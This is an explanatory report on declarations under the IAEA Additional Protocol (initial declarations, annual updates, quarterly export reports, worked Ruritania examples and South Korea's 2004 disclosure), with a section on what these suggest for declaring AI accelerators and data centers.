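# Annual updates and quarterly export reports under the IAEA Additional Protocol, and what they suggest for declaring AI chips and data centers

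## What the Additional Protocol asks states to declare, and when

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency), which verifies that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. It supplements the state's earlier safeguards agreement, under which the state accounts to the Agency for its nuclear material and admits inspectors. Once a protocol is in force, the state must also describe its nuclear research, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its factories for certain equipment, its uranium mines and its plans, and it must report exports of listed nuclear equipment. Inspectors may also visit more places. The protocol aims to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones, according to *Additional Protocol* (2021), a short reference guide from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation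 Studies.

Each state concludes its own protocol, but the wording comes from a common template, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), also known as INFCIRC/540.

### Safeguards before 1997

Most safeguards agreements follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party must conclude a "comprehensive" safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful nuclear activities. As in a financial audit, the state reports how much material it holds and how much moves in and out, and inspectors check the reports at the facilities the state has declared. If a state diverts enough material for a weapon, the IAEA should notice in time for other governments to react.

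An audit of this kind can find material missing from the books, but it is much weaker at finding material that was never entered in them, and Iraq exploited that weakness. Iraq was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive agreement in force, and the Agency was inspecting there, but it did not detect the clandestine weapons program that came to light in 1991. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, note that Iraq did some of this work in buildings next door to the ones inspectors were visiting. The agreement essentially confined inspectors to particular points inside declared facilities and gave the Agency little information about nuclear activities elsewhere in the country. The history's chapter on Iraq describes several gaps, including ones concerning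 access, raw and exempted uranium, fuel-cycle work that uses no nuclear material, imports, and notice of new construction. Most of these correspond to a provision in the protocol.

The Agency could make some fixes without a new treaty, such as its 1992 change to how and when states must submit design information for their facilities. Other fixes went beyond its existing legal authority, so after several years of studies and field trials, its staff drafted a model protocol in 1996. The Agency's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, gave the draft to a negotiating committee known as Committee 24, which worked from July 1996 to April 1997. The Board approved the resulting protocol on 15 May 1997.

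### The contents of Article 2

Article 2.a of the model lists ten kinds of information, numbered (i) to (x). Article 2.b adds two more that a state must make "every reasonable effort" to provide.

Item (i) covers research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material. The state gives the location and a general description of this work, wherever it takes place, if the government funds, specifically authorizes or controls it, or if someone carries it out on the government's behalf. The fuel cycle runs from the conversion of uranium through enrichment (raising the share of the isotope uranium-235), fuel fabrication and reactors to reprocessing (separating plutonium and uranium from spent fuel) and the processing of certain wastes. The definition excludes basic science and work on medical and agricultural uses. The older system of material accounts had little to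 record about a laboratory that spins empty centrifuges, because it holds no uranium, but item (i) covers such a laboratory if the government backs its work. For private research without government backing, Article 2.b sets the weaker "reasonable effort" duty and limits it to enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of waste that contains weapon-usable material, presumably because the government may not know about such research.

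Item (iii) is the most relevant to what happened in Iraq. It requires the state to provide a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including the building's use and, if the use doesn't make them obvious, its contents. A "site" is the area that the state itself marks out around a facility in its design information, including any closed-down facilities and essential services there, such as waste stores. Item (iv) covers industry. The state must describe the scale of operations at each location that carries out an activity listed in Annex I, such as making centrifuge parts.

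Items (v) and (vi) cover uranium and thorium before they are pure enough for fuel or enrichment. For uranium mines, and for plants that concentrate uranium or thorium, the state declares location, operating status and estimated annual capacity, along with current production for the country as a whole. The Agency can ask for the output of a single mine. The state also declares stocks at any location that holds more than ten metric tons of uranium or twenty of thorium. It must add up smaller holdings of more than one ton each and report the total if it exceeds the same thresholds. Exports and imports for non-nuclear purposes follow a similar rule. Successive exports to the same state are added together over the year, as are successive imports, so splitting a shipment does not avoid the rule.

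Item (vii) covers the quantities, uses and locations of material exempted from ordinary safeguards, for instance because the quantity is small or the use is non-nuclear. Under item (viii), the state reports the location or further processing of intermediate- and high-level waste that contains plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 and on which safeguards have ended. Processing means any step that separates elements and might recover something usable, so repackaging does not count.

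Item (ix) covers trade in equipment. For each export of anything on the Annex II list, the exporting state reports what it is sending, the quantity, the intended place of use in the receiving country, and the actual or expected export date. The importing state has to confirm an import only if the Agency asks.

Under item (x), the state submits its general plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years, once its own authorities have approved them. The state provides the remaining information only if the Agency asks for it. Under item (ii), the Agency can propose that a state supply extra operational information about places that use nuclear material, but the state has to supply it only if it agrees to. Article 2.b lets the Agency ask about a location outside a site that it suspects of serving the site, and Article 2.c lets it ask for clarification of anything the state has declared.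 Article 15 requires the Agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets it receives this way.

### The Article 3 timetable

Article 3 attaches a deadline to most of these items.

| Information | Article | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Government-backed research, site buildings, Annex I activities, mines and concentration plants, stocks of unrefined uranium and thorium, exempted material, ten-year plans, and certain private research | 2.a.(i), (iii), (iv), (v), (vi)(a), (vii), (x); 2.b.(i) | Initial declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force; annual update by 15 May, covering the previous calendar year |
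| Exports and imports of unrefined uranium and thorium for non-nuclear purposes | 2.a.(vi)(b), (c) | By 15 May, covering the previous calendar year |
| Exports of Annex II items | 2.a.(ix)(a) | Every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end |
| Waste outside safeguards that contains plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 | 2.a.(viii) | 180 days before further processing; changes of location by 15 May, covering the previous calendar year |
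| Import confirmation | 2.a.(ix)(b) | Within 60 days of the Agency's request |
| Extra operational information | 2.a.(ii) | On a schedule that the state and the Agency agree |
| Locations that may serve a site; clarifications | 2.b.(ii); 2.c | On request, with no fixed number of days |

A state with nothing new to report in its annual update must say so, which lets the Agency tell an uneventful year from a missing report.

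The reporting lag, meaning the time between an event and the deadline for reporting it, is generally longer for annual updates than for quarterly export reports. If a company opens a centrifuge workshop on 1 January, the government has about 500 days to declare it, until 15 May of the following year. If the workshop opens on 31 December, the government has 135 days. For an Annex II export, which is reported quarterly, the lag ranges from 60 days for a shipment on the last day of a quarter to about 150 days for one on the first day. Some exports are reported only annually, such as unrefined uranium for a non-nuclear use.

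### The annexes and complementary access

Annex I lists fifteen activities, and a state must declare the scale of each one at each location. Seven concern equipment for enrichment. The rest include making zirconium tubes, heavy water, reactor control rods and flasks for spent fuel, and building hot cells, which are heavily shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control.

Annex II, the longer and more technical list, covers equipment and non-nuclear material whose exports a state must report, from complete reactors to pumps and pressure tubes. The Board adopted it in 1993 for an earlier voluntary reporting scheme. It consists of items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, and Rosenthal and colleagues point out that neither annex includes dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. The Board can amend both lists on the advice of a group of experts,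 and a change takes effect four months after the Board adopts it.

Complementary access gives inspectors the right to visit places that routine inspections of nuclear material don't cover. The Agency must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a place on a site where inspectors are already at work. It may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It visits sites, mines and similar locations selectively, and visits research laboratories and Annex I factories outside those sites only to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

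### Who is bound

No state has to conclude a protocol, but the terms bind any state that brings one into force. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had a protocol and 47 did not. The 144 were 138 states with comprehensive agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had since joined. A Japanese statement to the Board that month, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), counted 140 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. This matches the result of adding Guinea and Somalia to the earlier 138, and implies a total of about 146 states with a protocol.

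A state with a comprehensive agreement must accept every measure in the model protocol, while a nuclear-weapon state chooses the measures it considers useful for non-proliferation and compatible with its NPT obligations. All five nuclear-weapon states have protocols in force, the last being the United States, as Nuclear Engineering International's *US Additional Protocol enters into force* reported at the time. The contents of these protocols vary widely. The United States accepted all the measures but kept the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, China and Russia accepted only the measures that concern their links with non-nuclear-weapon states. Rosenthal and colleagues still judge that the Board could not have approved the model unless the nuclear-weapon states had been willing to accept some of it.

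Several countries with substantial nuclear programs have no Additional Protocol in force. In March 2009, Rosenthal and colleagues counted six non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Only Mexico has since brought one into force. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Iran signed one in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily for a time (IAEA 2025), but never ratified it. Israel and Pakistan, which are not parties to the NPT, also have none.

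Brazil objects in principle to turning a voluntary measure into the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, while Japan and the EU already call a comprehensive agreement plus a protocol the current verification standard. This disagreement affects new nuclear programs. A planned nuclear cooperation deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia leaves out the protocol, but in November 2026 the Agency's chief called the deal's inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*).

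### AI accelerators and data centers

AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) sold for data centers and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A data center is a building or campus that houses computers with their power supply and cooling; the largest ones for AI hold many thousands of accelerators wired together. Training the most capable models takes many accelerators, and unlike software, accelerators are physical objects that a company has to make, ship and install. People who design international agreements on AI therefore see them as something a state could declare and an inspector could count. They want declarations of both shipments and installed stock because neither is enough alone. A shipment report might show that 10,000 accelerators went to a country, but not whether they are still there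 a year later. A data-center inventory gives the number at each declared site but leaves out any site the state has hidden. With both, an inspector can start from last year's inventory, add arrivals, subtract departures and retirements, and ask about any chips missing from this year's inventory.

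## Preparing the initial declaration in 180 days

A state must send the IAEA an initial declaration within 180 days of the Additional Protocol's entry into force. This declaration provides the first inventory for year-to-year comparisons. It covers eight of the items in Article 2, and for several of these a government may have no existing register to copy from.

The most detailed instructions are in the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), a revision of guidelines first published in 1997. The guidelines are advisory, but almost every state that had submitted declarations before 2004 had followed the earlier version. Two later manuals, both listed in the IAEA's *Guidance Documents* for states, supplement them. *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (IAEA, 2016), number 21 in the Agency's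 Services Series, covers each obligation in turn. Number 33 (IAEA, 2016) is a practical guide to providing information.

### Finding out who holds the information

The government office responsible for safeguards, which may be part of a wider nuclear regulator, prepares the declaration. It already knows who runs the country's reactors and fuel plants, because those operators report their nuclear material to it. It may not know about a university group that studies reprocessing or a private company that makes reactor parts, since neither needs to hold any uranium. Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, who work at US national laboratories, call finding all these activities one of the most daunting parts of the job. Their 2017 paper, *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, draws on an American program that helps other governments prepare declarations.

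The recommended method is a repeatable search of public information. The office first lists organizations that might be involved, including universities and hospitals, and then picks sources such as company websites, trade publications and research journals. It writes search terms and decides in advance who will search, how often, and how to follow up on and store what they find. Officials then have to contact the organizations, most of which will be unfamiliar with safeguards.

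A questionnaire from DAE Myanmar, the country's atomic energy department, is one example of such a request. The recipient ticks yes or no for ten kinds of information, with separate boxes for seven areas of fuel-cycle research and for all fifteen Annex I activities. Each yes requires a further form. Kovacic and colleagues advise keeping a record of the "no" answers too, so that the office can give its reasons if the Agency later asks why a laboratory is missing from the declaration.

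Deciding which research to declare takes the most judgment, because the protocol leaves out basic science. The IAEA suggests asking whether the research, if it succeeded, would have a direct application, and whether that application relates directly to developing one of the fuel-cycle processes that the protocol lists. If both answers are yes, the state should declare the research. Measuring chemical reaction rates for a new reprocessing method counts, while similar chemistry aimed at recovering a medical isotope does not. Computer simulations and research on preventing reactor accidents can also count, but studies of the health effects of low-dose radiation do not.

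An entry describes the project only in general terms, including its aims, its progress and the government's connection with it. The location has to be more exact, because the Agency may want to visit. States also declare government-backed work abroad. In the guidelines' running example, the imaginary country of Ruritania declares a study of nuclear waste that its specialists are helping to carry out in another imaginary country, Uratopia.

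### Site boundaries and building descriptions

The state sets the boundary of each nuclear site. Most boundaries are obvious, and the IAEA's advice mainly covers the less clear cases. Nearby installations that provide essential services belong to the site regardless of who owns them, and a site may consist of two or more separate areas. A closed-down facility still has a site until the state declares that it has been decommissioned and the IAEA agrees. Universities and former nuclear research centers are harder, because most of their buildings may now have nothing to do with nuclear work. The IAEA asks states to declare the relevant buildings and separately describe the others nearby, especially any that once held nuclear material.

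A state could abuse this freedom by drawing the boundary to leave out a building it would rather not describe. The IAEA therefore recommends that a state explain any boundary that looks odd, as Ruritania does for its nuclear research center, labeled AEC-NRC. The boundary it gave the Agency years earlier included three buildings where scientists had studied how to extract uranium from low-grade ore, but the new one excludes them. Ruritania explains in an attached note that the work stopped once it was clear that extraction would cost more than buying uranium, and that private companies now own the buildings and use them for bioengineering and solid-state physics. The owners consider their work highly proprietary but are willing to meet the Agency. The explanation seems reasonable, but it also gives the Agency three specific buildings to ask about.

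Every building inside the boundary gets its own entry. Ruritania's declaration for AEC-NRC has 26, including a pilot enrichment plant, a research reactor, a cafeteria, a visitor center and four security gates. Each entry should give the building's size, use and contents. For the main nuclear facilities, the state can refer to design information the IAEA already has. The site map should show the boundary, buildings, roads and railways, preferably with coordinates so that analysts can find the buildings on satellite images. The IAEA would also like to know what a building was used for in the past, particularly if the work involved nuclear material, but the protocol does not require this.

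Some buildings contain things that the state doesn't want inspectors to see, such as security systems or commercial secrets. Article 7 of the protocol allows "managed access", in which the state limits what inspectors see or do, for instance by covering a machine. Inspectors must still be able to obtain credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA asks states to flag these places in the declaration where practical. Ruritania flags the building that houses the site's physical protection services, and parts of its enrichment development center. If a place on a site will always need managed access, the state should propose its arrangements as soon as possible. Inspectors may give as little as two hours' notice on a site, which leaves little time to negotiate what to cover.

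### Numbering and cross-references

The state submits a separate declaration for each article of the protocol and for each site, and numbers them all in one continuous sequence. A state with five sites would normally send twelve declarations in its initial set, five for the sites and seven for the other articles. Entry numbers restart at 1 in each declaration, so "3-21" means entry 21 of declaration 3, and no other entry from that state has the same label.

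States use these labels to link entries about the same place. Ruritania's entry 3-21 covers its enrichment development center, a one-floor building of 1,070 square meters. It refers to entry 2-1, a feasibility study of laser enrichment, and to entry 5-1, a workshop listed in the declaration on Annex I manufacturing. An analyst can therefore see, without comparing addresses, that researchers are studying one enrichment method in the same building where the workshop makes centrifuge parts for another. In later years, the labels also let the state replace one entry without resending the rest, or write "No change" for a whole declaration.

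### Ruritania's first year

Ruritania's protocol enters into force on 30 April 2001. The IAEA's guidelines set out what the government then owes, and when:

| Due date | What is due | Period or date covered | Declaration numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2001 | First quarterly export report | 30 April to 30 June 2001 | 1 |
| 27 October 2001 | Initial declaration | As of 1 October 2001 | 2–10 |
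| 29 November 2001 | Quarterly export report | July to September 2001 | 11 |
| 1 March 2002 | Quarterly export report | October to December 2001 | 12 |
| 15 May 2002 | First annual update | Remainder of 2001 | 13–22 |

The export report is due 59 days before the initial declaration. Ruritania has to send one even if it has exported nothing, which the US Department of Energy (2021) calls a "null declaration".

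Every state's first export report is due before its initial declaration. The report is due 60 days after the end of the quarter in which the protocol enters into force, so at most 151 days after that date, and the declaration is due at 180 days. A government has about six months to survey its laboratories and factories, but it needs a way to record exports from the first day.

This order limits what the Agency can do with the first export report. Suppose Ruritania reports in August that it sold centrifuge parts in May. The Agency can ask the importing state to confirm the purchase, but it may have to wait until late October to learn which Ruritanian factories make such parts, and on what scale. If an AI agreement used the same sequence, the first shipment report would arrive before there was an opening inventory to compare it with.

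### Choosing the "as of" date

The initial declaration normally describes the state's activities on a single day, called the "as of" date. The state can pick any day from entry into force to the end of the 180 days. In the IAEA's examples, Ruritania picks 1 October 2001 and prepares its declarations on 14 October, about two weeks before they are due. Its first annual update, due on 15 May 2002, has to cover what changed during the rest of 2001. The examples are inconsistent about when that period starts. The update for the research center's site starts on 2 October, the day after the "as of" date, while the update on government research starts on 1 May. Starting on 2 October makes more sense, since the initial declaration already describes the situation on 1 October.

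The choice of "as of" date can also determine when the first annual update is due. If a state's protocol enters into force on 1 September 2001, its 180 days run until 28 February 2002 and include 31 December, which the IAEA suggests as the "as of" date in such cases. A declaration as of 31 December leaves no later changes in 2001 to report, so the first annual update covers 2002 and is due on 15 May 2003. If the state chose 1 October instead, it would owe an update covering the last three months of 2001 on 15 May 2002, 76 days after the deadline for the initial declaration.

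The Agency loses little if the state skips that extra update. Changes from October to December appear in the initial declaration, which arrives by the end of February, earlier than the May update would. A change on 1 January 2002 may go unreported for about 500 days, but that is also the longest lag in an ordinary year.

Only a state whose protocol takes effect on or after 4 July can use this option, because 31 December is otherwise more than 180 days away. The choice does not change deadlines outside the initial declaration. In the example, the first export report is still due on 29 November 2001. Reports on waste that has moved, and on trade in unrefined uranium and thorium for non-nuclear purposes, are still due on 15 May 2002.

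### Software for preparing and sending declarations

In 2004 the Agency offered states a free program on CD-ROM, the Protocol Reporter, which collected entries and put them into the standard format. A state could send the file on a diskette by diplomatic pouch or as an encrypted e-mail attachment, or it could submit its declaration on paper.

In 2016 the Agency released Protocol Reporter 3.0, a redesigned version it had developed with the US Department of Energy. According to Kovacic and colleagues, this was the first version that let a government divide the work efficiently. A site manager or laboratory can draft entries in "contributor" mode without knowing much about the protocol, and the safeguards office reviews and assembles them in "State Authority" mode.

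Officials use another program, the AP Declaration Helper, earlier, when they have found an activity but don't know whether to declare it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration developed it with the IAEA. The user answers yes-or-no questions about the activity's technical details, and the program indicates whether the state probably has to declare it. In the workshops that Kovacic and colleagues describe, officials search public sources, check what they find with the Helper and enter the declarable activities in the Protocol Reporter. They finish with a draft initial declaration, which their government still has to check and approve.

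The main change since then is in how states send declarations. In 2017 the IAEA launched the *State Declarations Portal*, a secure website through which it and national authorities exchange information. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA reported, 127 states had joined, and the portal accepted Additional Protocol declarations as well as nuclear material accounts. The portal now does much of what the diskettes and encrypted e-mails did, but states still need preparation software. National authorities can request that software through the portal, according to the IAEA's *Forms and Templates* page.

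### South Korea in 2004

South Korea's first declaration was much less routine than Ruritania's. Its protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004. On 23 August, 186 days later and six days over the limit, the government told the Agency in connection with its initial declaration that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The Agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, gave the details that November in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

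The scientists had started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 percent, and the highest was 77 percent. The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June 2004 and that the institute's president alone had authorized them. About 14 scientists had taken part.

Inspectors arrived within a week of the disclosure. By November the Agency knew of four kinds of work that South Korea should have reported under its safeguards agreement, and it had learned of them in different ways:

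| Activity | When it took place | How the Agency learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment of uranium | 2000, after related experiments from 1993 | South Korea disclosed it on 23 August 2004 |
| Production of about 154 kg of natural uranium metal | 1980s | South Korea told inspectors during the visits that followed |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | The Agency found traces in samples from 1997; South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004 |
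| Chemical enrichment of uranium | 1979–1981 | The Agency asked about it after finding public information; South Korea declared it in October 2004 |

South Korea estimated that the irradiated fuel contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, and ElBaradei judged that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant. He still called the failure to report enrichment and plutonium separation a matter of serious concern, though he found no indication that the experiments had continued. The Board shared his concern at the end of its discussion on 26 November, according to the IAEA (2004).

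The timing suggests that preparing the declaration helped reveal the laser experiments, although ElBaradei did not say so. The protocol required South Korea to declare government-backed enrichment research even if it used no uranium, so officials had to find out what the institute's laser program involved. They had reason to be careful, because the Agency had asked to visit the laser center in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea had refused both times. Refusing became harder once the protocol was in force, and samples from the building might have revealed uranium that the declaration didn't mention. It is hard to say how much of the disclosure came from preparing the declaration and how much from the prospect of inspectors taking samples.

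An initial declaration describes the present, so the protocol did not strictly require a history of the laboratory. The IAEA treats a building's earlier uses as helpful extra information. But officials could hardly describe the laser program in 2004 without deciding what to say about its recent past. The experiments had used nuclear material, so South Korea should have reported them years earlier under its safeguards agreement.

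However, the declaration left out some of South Korea's past work on uranium metal, which came to light only through the Agency's inspections. It also omitted the chemical enrichment experiment, which had ended 23 years earlier. Officials may have found some of this work hard to reconstruct. South Korea had dismantled its three uranium metal laboratories in 1994, and officials said that no operating records or technical reports remained from the plutonium experiment. The same problem kept inspectors from confirming how much uranium metal the laboratories had made.

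The 180-day deadline also delayed the Agency's environmental sampling. When inspectors finally visited the laser center in March 2004, South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration. Its officials were still saying that the laser program had used no nuclear material. A long deadline gives an honest government time to find out what its laboratories have done, but in this case it also gave South Korea a reason to put off a test that could have contradicted its claim.

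## Preparing the annual update due by 15 May

After sending its initial declaration, a state must send the Agency an update by 15 May each year. The update covers the previous calendar year and the same eight items as the initial declaration, with descriptions that are accurate as of 31 December. Two other reports are due on the same day, one on trade in unrefined uranium and thorium for non-nuclear purposes and one on waste that has moved.

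Ruritania, the imaginary country in the IAEA's 2004 guidelines, prepares its first update on 2 May 2002. It consists of ten declarations, most of them short:

| Declaration | Subject | What Ruritania sends |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Government-backed research | New status of three of its five projects |
| 14 | Research center site (AEC-NRC) | One changed building out of 26 |
| 15 | Power reactor site (RBA) | "No change" |
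| 16 | Annex I manufacturing | A larger heavy-water plant; hot cells under construction |
| 17 | Mines and concentration plants | A thorium plant closed for at least two years; national thorium output of zero |
| 18 | Unrefined uranium and thorium | New figures for all six stocks; five exports; three imports |
| 19 | Exempted material | A smaller stock of depleted uranium at one company |
| 20 | Ten-year plans | One revised plan for new reactors |
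| 21 | Private research | "No change" |
| 22 | Waste outside safeguards | One move; one notice of future processing |

### Changed entries, "No change" and "Nothing to declare"

If something in an entry has changed, the state submits the whole entry again and gives the number of the entry it updates. For example, Ruritania's entry 14-1 repeats the floor area of building RA-18, although the only change is that the Advanced Projects Agency, a government laboratory, now leases half the space instead of a third. If nothing in a declaration has changed, the state writes "No change" in the header and sends no entries. "Nothing to declare" means that the state has nothing of that kind, as when a country has no uranium mines.

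A state that updates some entries in a declaration can leave out the others, and the Agency will assume they are still valid. This saves a lot of work. Ruritania's initial declaration had more than 70 entries, and its first update resubmits only 15 of them, marks another 16 "No change", and leaves out the rest.

An entry therefore stays in force until the state ends it. If a research project stops, the state reports it one last time and notes that it has stopped. If a factory stops making an Annex I item, the state also submits a final entry and need not mention the factory again unless production restarts. If a mine has closed permanently, the state declares once that its capacity is zero.

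The weakness of this rule is that when an update omits an entry, the IAEA can't tell from the update alone whether someone checked and found nothing new or nobody checked. Ruritania's sample update may contain an example. Its site declaration reports that the Advanced Projects Agency has expanded its work in building RA-18. The only project the laboratory had declared there was entry 2-1, a feasibility study of laser enrichment that was "just beginning" in October 2001. The research update doesn't mention entry 2-1, so the study's declared status hasn't changed. The laboratory may be using the extra space for something else, but an analyst who compared the two declarations would have good reason to ask about the study.

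The rule also works badly for figures that describe a period, such as annual production. Ruritania's initial declaration put its annual uranium production at 250 metric tons. The update gives a new national total for thorium but none for uranium, which, taken literally, means that uranium production is still 250 tons. A country is unlikely to mine exactly the same amount two years in a row, so a careful government would send new production figures every year, even if it considers the mines unchanged.

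The Agency takes on some of the work that the state saves, because it has to piece together the current description of a site from several years of declarations. After Ruritania's first update, for example, the current entry for building RA-18 is in declaration 14, while the entries for the other 25 buildings are still in declaration 3.

### A new workshop in March and more centrifuges in October

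Suppose two things change at Ruritania's research center during 2002. In March, the center converts building RA-8 from a stores annex into an electronics workshop. In October, Rotating Machines Inc., which makes centrifuges and their rotor tubes in building RA-18, raises its output from eight centrifuges a month to sixteen. Ruritania must tell the Agency about both changes by 15 May 2003.

By then it will have sent declaration 23, which answers a question from the Agency, and four more quarterly export reports, numbered 24 to 27. If it has sent nothing else, the annual update starts at number 28. The relevant parts would look like this:

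| New entry | Refers to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 29-1 (AEC-NRC site) | 3-11 | Building RA-8. One floor, 510 square meters. Electronics workshop serving the site; stores annex until March 2002. |
| 31-1 (Annex I manufacturing) | 5-1, 14-1 | Rotating Machines Inc., building RA-18. Manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes and assembly of centrifuges. Capacity about 200 a year; 120 made in 2002. Output rose from 8 to 16 a month in October. Managed access needed in some areas. |

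Entry 29-1 replaces the old description of RA-8. If nothing else on the site has changed, it is the only entry declaration 29 needs. Entry 31-1 replaces 5-1, the earlier entry on the company. Its second reference points to the latest description of the building where the company works.

The March conversion takes place while officials are preparing the update for 2001, due on 15 May 2002. They may already know about the new workshop, but that update describes the site on 31 December 2001, when RA-8 was still a stores annex. They can tell the Agency about the conversion early or leave it for the next update, about 14 months after the change.

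The October increase could be hard to see even in a correct declaration. The IAEA lets a state describe the scale of manufacturing by giving either the factory's capacity and how much of it was used, or just the year's production. Rotating Machines made 120 centrifuges in 2002, 72 in the first nine months and 48 in the last three. At the old rate it would have made 96, so doubling the monthly rate in October raised the annual total by only 25 percent. If Ruritania gave only annual totals, the full effect would first appear in the figure for 2003, which would be 192 and is due in May 2004. The sentence about monthly output in entry 31-1 avoids this problem, but the guidelines don't require it.

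### Uranium and thorium for non-nuclear use

The declaration on unrefined uranium and thorium has three parts, covering stocks, exports and imports. The first part lists the stocks on 31 December and is an ordinary update. Leaving out unchanged entries saves little here, because stocks tend to change. In Ruritania's example, all six stocks have changed since October, including a paint company's stock of uranium oxide, which rose from 58 to 60 tons.

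The other two parts list shipments during the year for non-nuclear purposes, such as making paint and ceramics. Shipments for nuclear use fall under the safeguards agreement. The thresholds are again ten tons of uranium and twenty of thorium, and small exports to the same country count together. Ruritania sends Smalitania 4.2 tons of uranium in October 2001, 3.2 tons in November and 4.9 tons on 13 December. No single shipment is large enough to report, but together they come to 12.3 tons, so Ruritania reports all three. Each gets its own entry with the date, the chemical composition and any country it passed through. Ruritania's safeguards office needs a record of small exports too, because it could not have known in October that it would have to report the first shipment.

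An exporter adds up small shipments to each country separately, while an importer adds up small shipments from all countries together. If two countries each send Smalitania only nine tons of uranium in a year, neither has to report it as an export, but Smalitania must report both amounts as imports if it has a protocol.

Exporters' and importers' figures can also differ even when both are correct, because exports count from the date of export and imports from the date of arrival. If Ruritania's December shipment reached Smalitania in January, Smalitania's imports from Ruritania in 2001 would be 7.4 tons. Unless Smalitania had imported more from other countries, it would owe no report for that year, while Ruritania would report 12.3 tons.

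The Agency may ask a state for the output of a particular mine. Neither Article 2 nor Article 3 of the protocol sets a deadline for the reply, but the guidelines suggest 60 days. The state can answer in its annual update if it sends the update within that time.

### Waste that has moved

The waste report lists each change of location during the year for the waste on which safeguards have ended. Much of this waste is a solid, such as glass, containing very low concentrations of plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233. Ruritania reports that it moved 15 cement blocks from its research center to a waste storage facility. The blocks contain hulls, the pieces of metal tubing left over when a plant dissolves spent fuel, along with 35 grams of plutonium and 40 grams of high-enriched uranium. The state does not have to give the quantities, but if it gives them, it can use the figures from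 when safeguards ended instead of measuring the waste again.

The report has no opening inventory and relies on the Agency already knowing where the waste is. If the Agency doesn't know, it contacts the state separately. The state never has to declare where all of this waste is on a given date, so if it forgot to report a move, the Agency's record could stay wrong for years.

Plans to process the waste further have a separate deadline, 180 days before the work begins. Ruritania intends to start recovering plutonium from a tank of liquid waste on 30 November 2002, so its notice is due by 3 June. It includes this notice in the declaration it prepares on 2 May. A state can wait until the 15 May deadline only if processing will start on or after 11 November.

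### Ten-year plans

The ten-year plans cover approved government and private projects. They help the Agency plan its own work and judge whether a country's current research fits the nuclear program it says it intends to build. The annual update contains only new plans and changes to old ones.

In its initial declaration, Ruritania planned a power station with three reactors of about 1,200 megawatts each, somewhere in the west of the country. In the update, it reduces the number of reactors to two, the first with a capacity of 1,300 megawatts, and names the site, Calorica. Construction of the first reactor should begin by February 2005, and construction of the second a year later.

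A state's duty to give the Agency early design information for a new reactor begins before construction does. Once the duty applies, the state updates the reactor's entry in its plans one last time to say so, then leaves the reactor out of later plans. Ruritania should soon reach this point with a second reactor at its existing power station, since construction is due to begin by the end of 2002. If it dropped the reactor without this final update, the Agency would have to assume that the reactor was still only planned.

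Other projects leave the declaration of plans when they become reportable under a different part of the protocol. Ruritania plans a laboratory test of laser enrichment, which will move to the research declaration when it starts. In the initial plans, the test is scheduled for 2003 to 2006, depending on the results of two studies. The research update extends one of these studies by a year, to December 2003, but the update to the plans doesn't mention the test. Its starting date is therefore unchanged, although the test may now have to begin later. An office that prepares the declarations one at a time could easily miss this kind of link, and cross-references between entries help to find it.

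### Corrections and the rush in May

A state can correct or add to its declarations at any time. Ruritania's update contains what looks like a late addition, a complex of ten hot cells whose construction started in July 2001. That was three months before the date that the initial declaration describes, so the hot cells should have been in that declaration. The new entry isn't marked as a correction, and a reader can identify the omission only from the construction date.

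States can also send the full update before 15 May. The IAEA asks them to send information as soon as it is ready, to reduce the problems caused by "a sudden flood of data on 15 May". The flood happens because every state's annual update is due on the same day. Initial declarations arrive at different times, because each state's 180 days start when its own protocol enters into force. If groups of states had different deadlines for the annual update, they could still all report on the same calendar year, which makes it easier to compare one country's exports with another's imports.

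National offices can't complete the annual update until the year it covers has ended, which leaves them four and a half months before the 15 May deadline. During those months they also prepare the fourth-quarter export report, due around 1 March, and the first-quarter report, due on 30 May.

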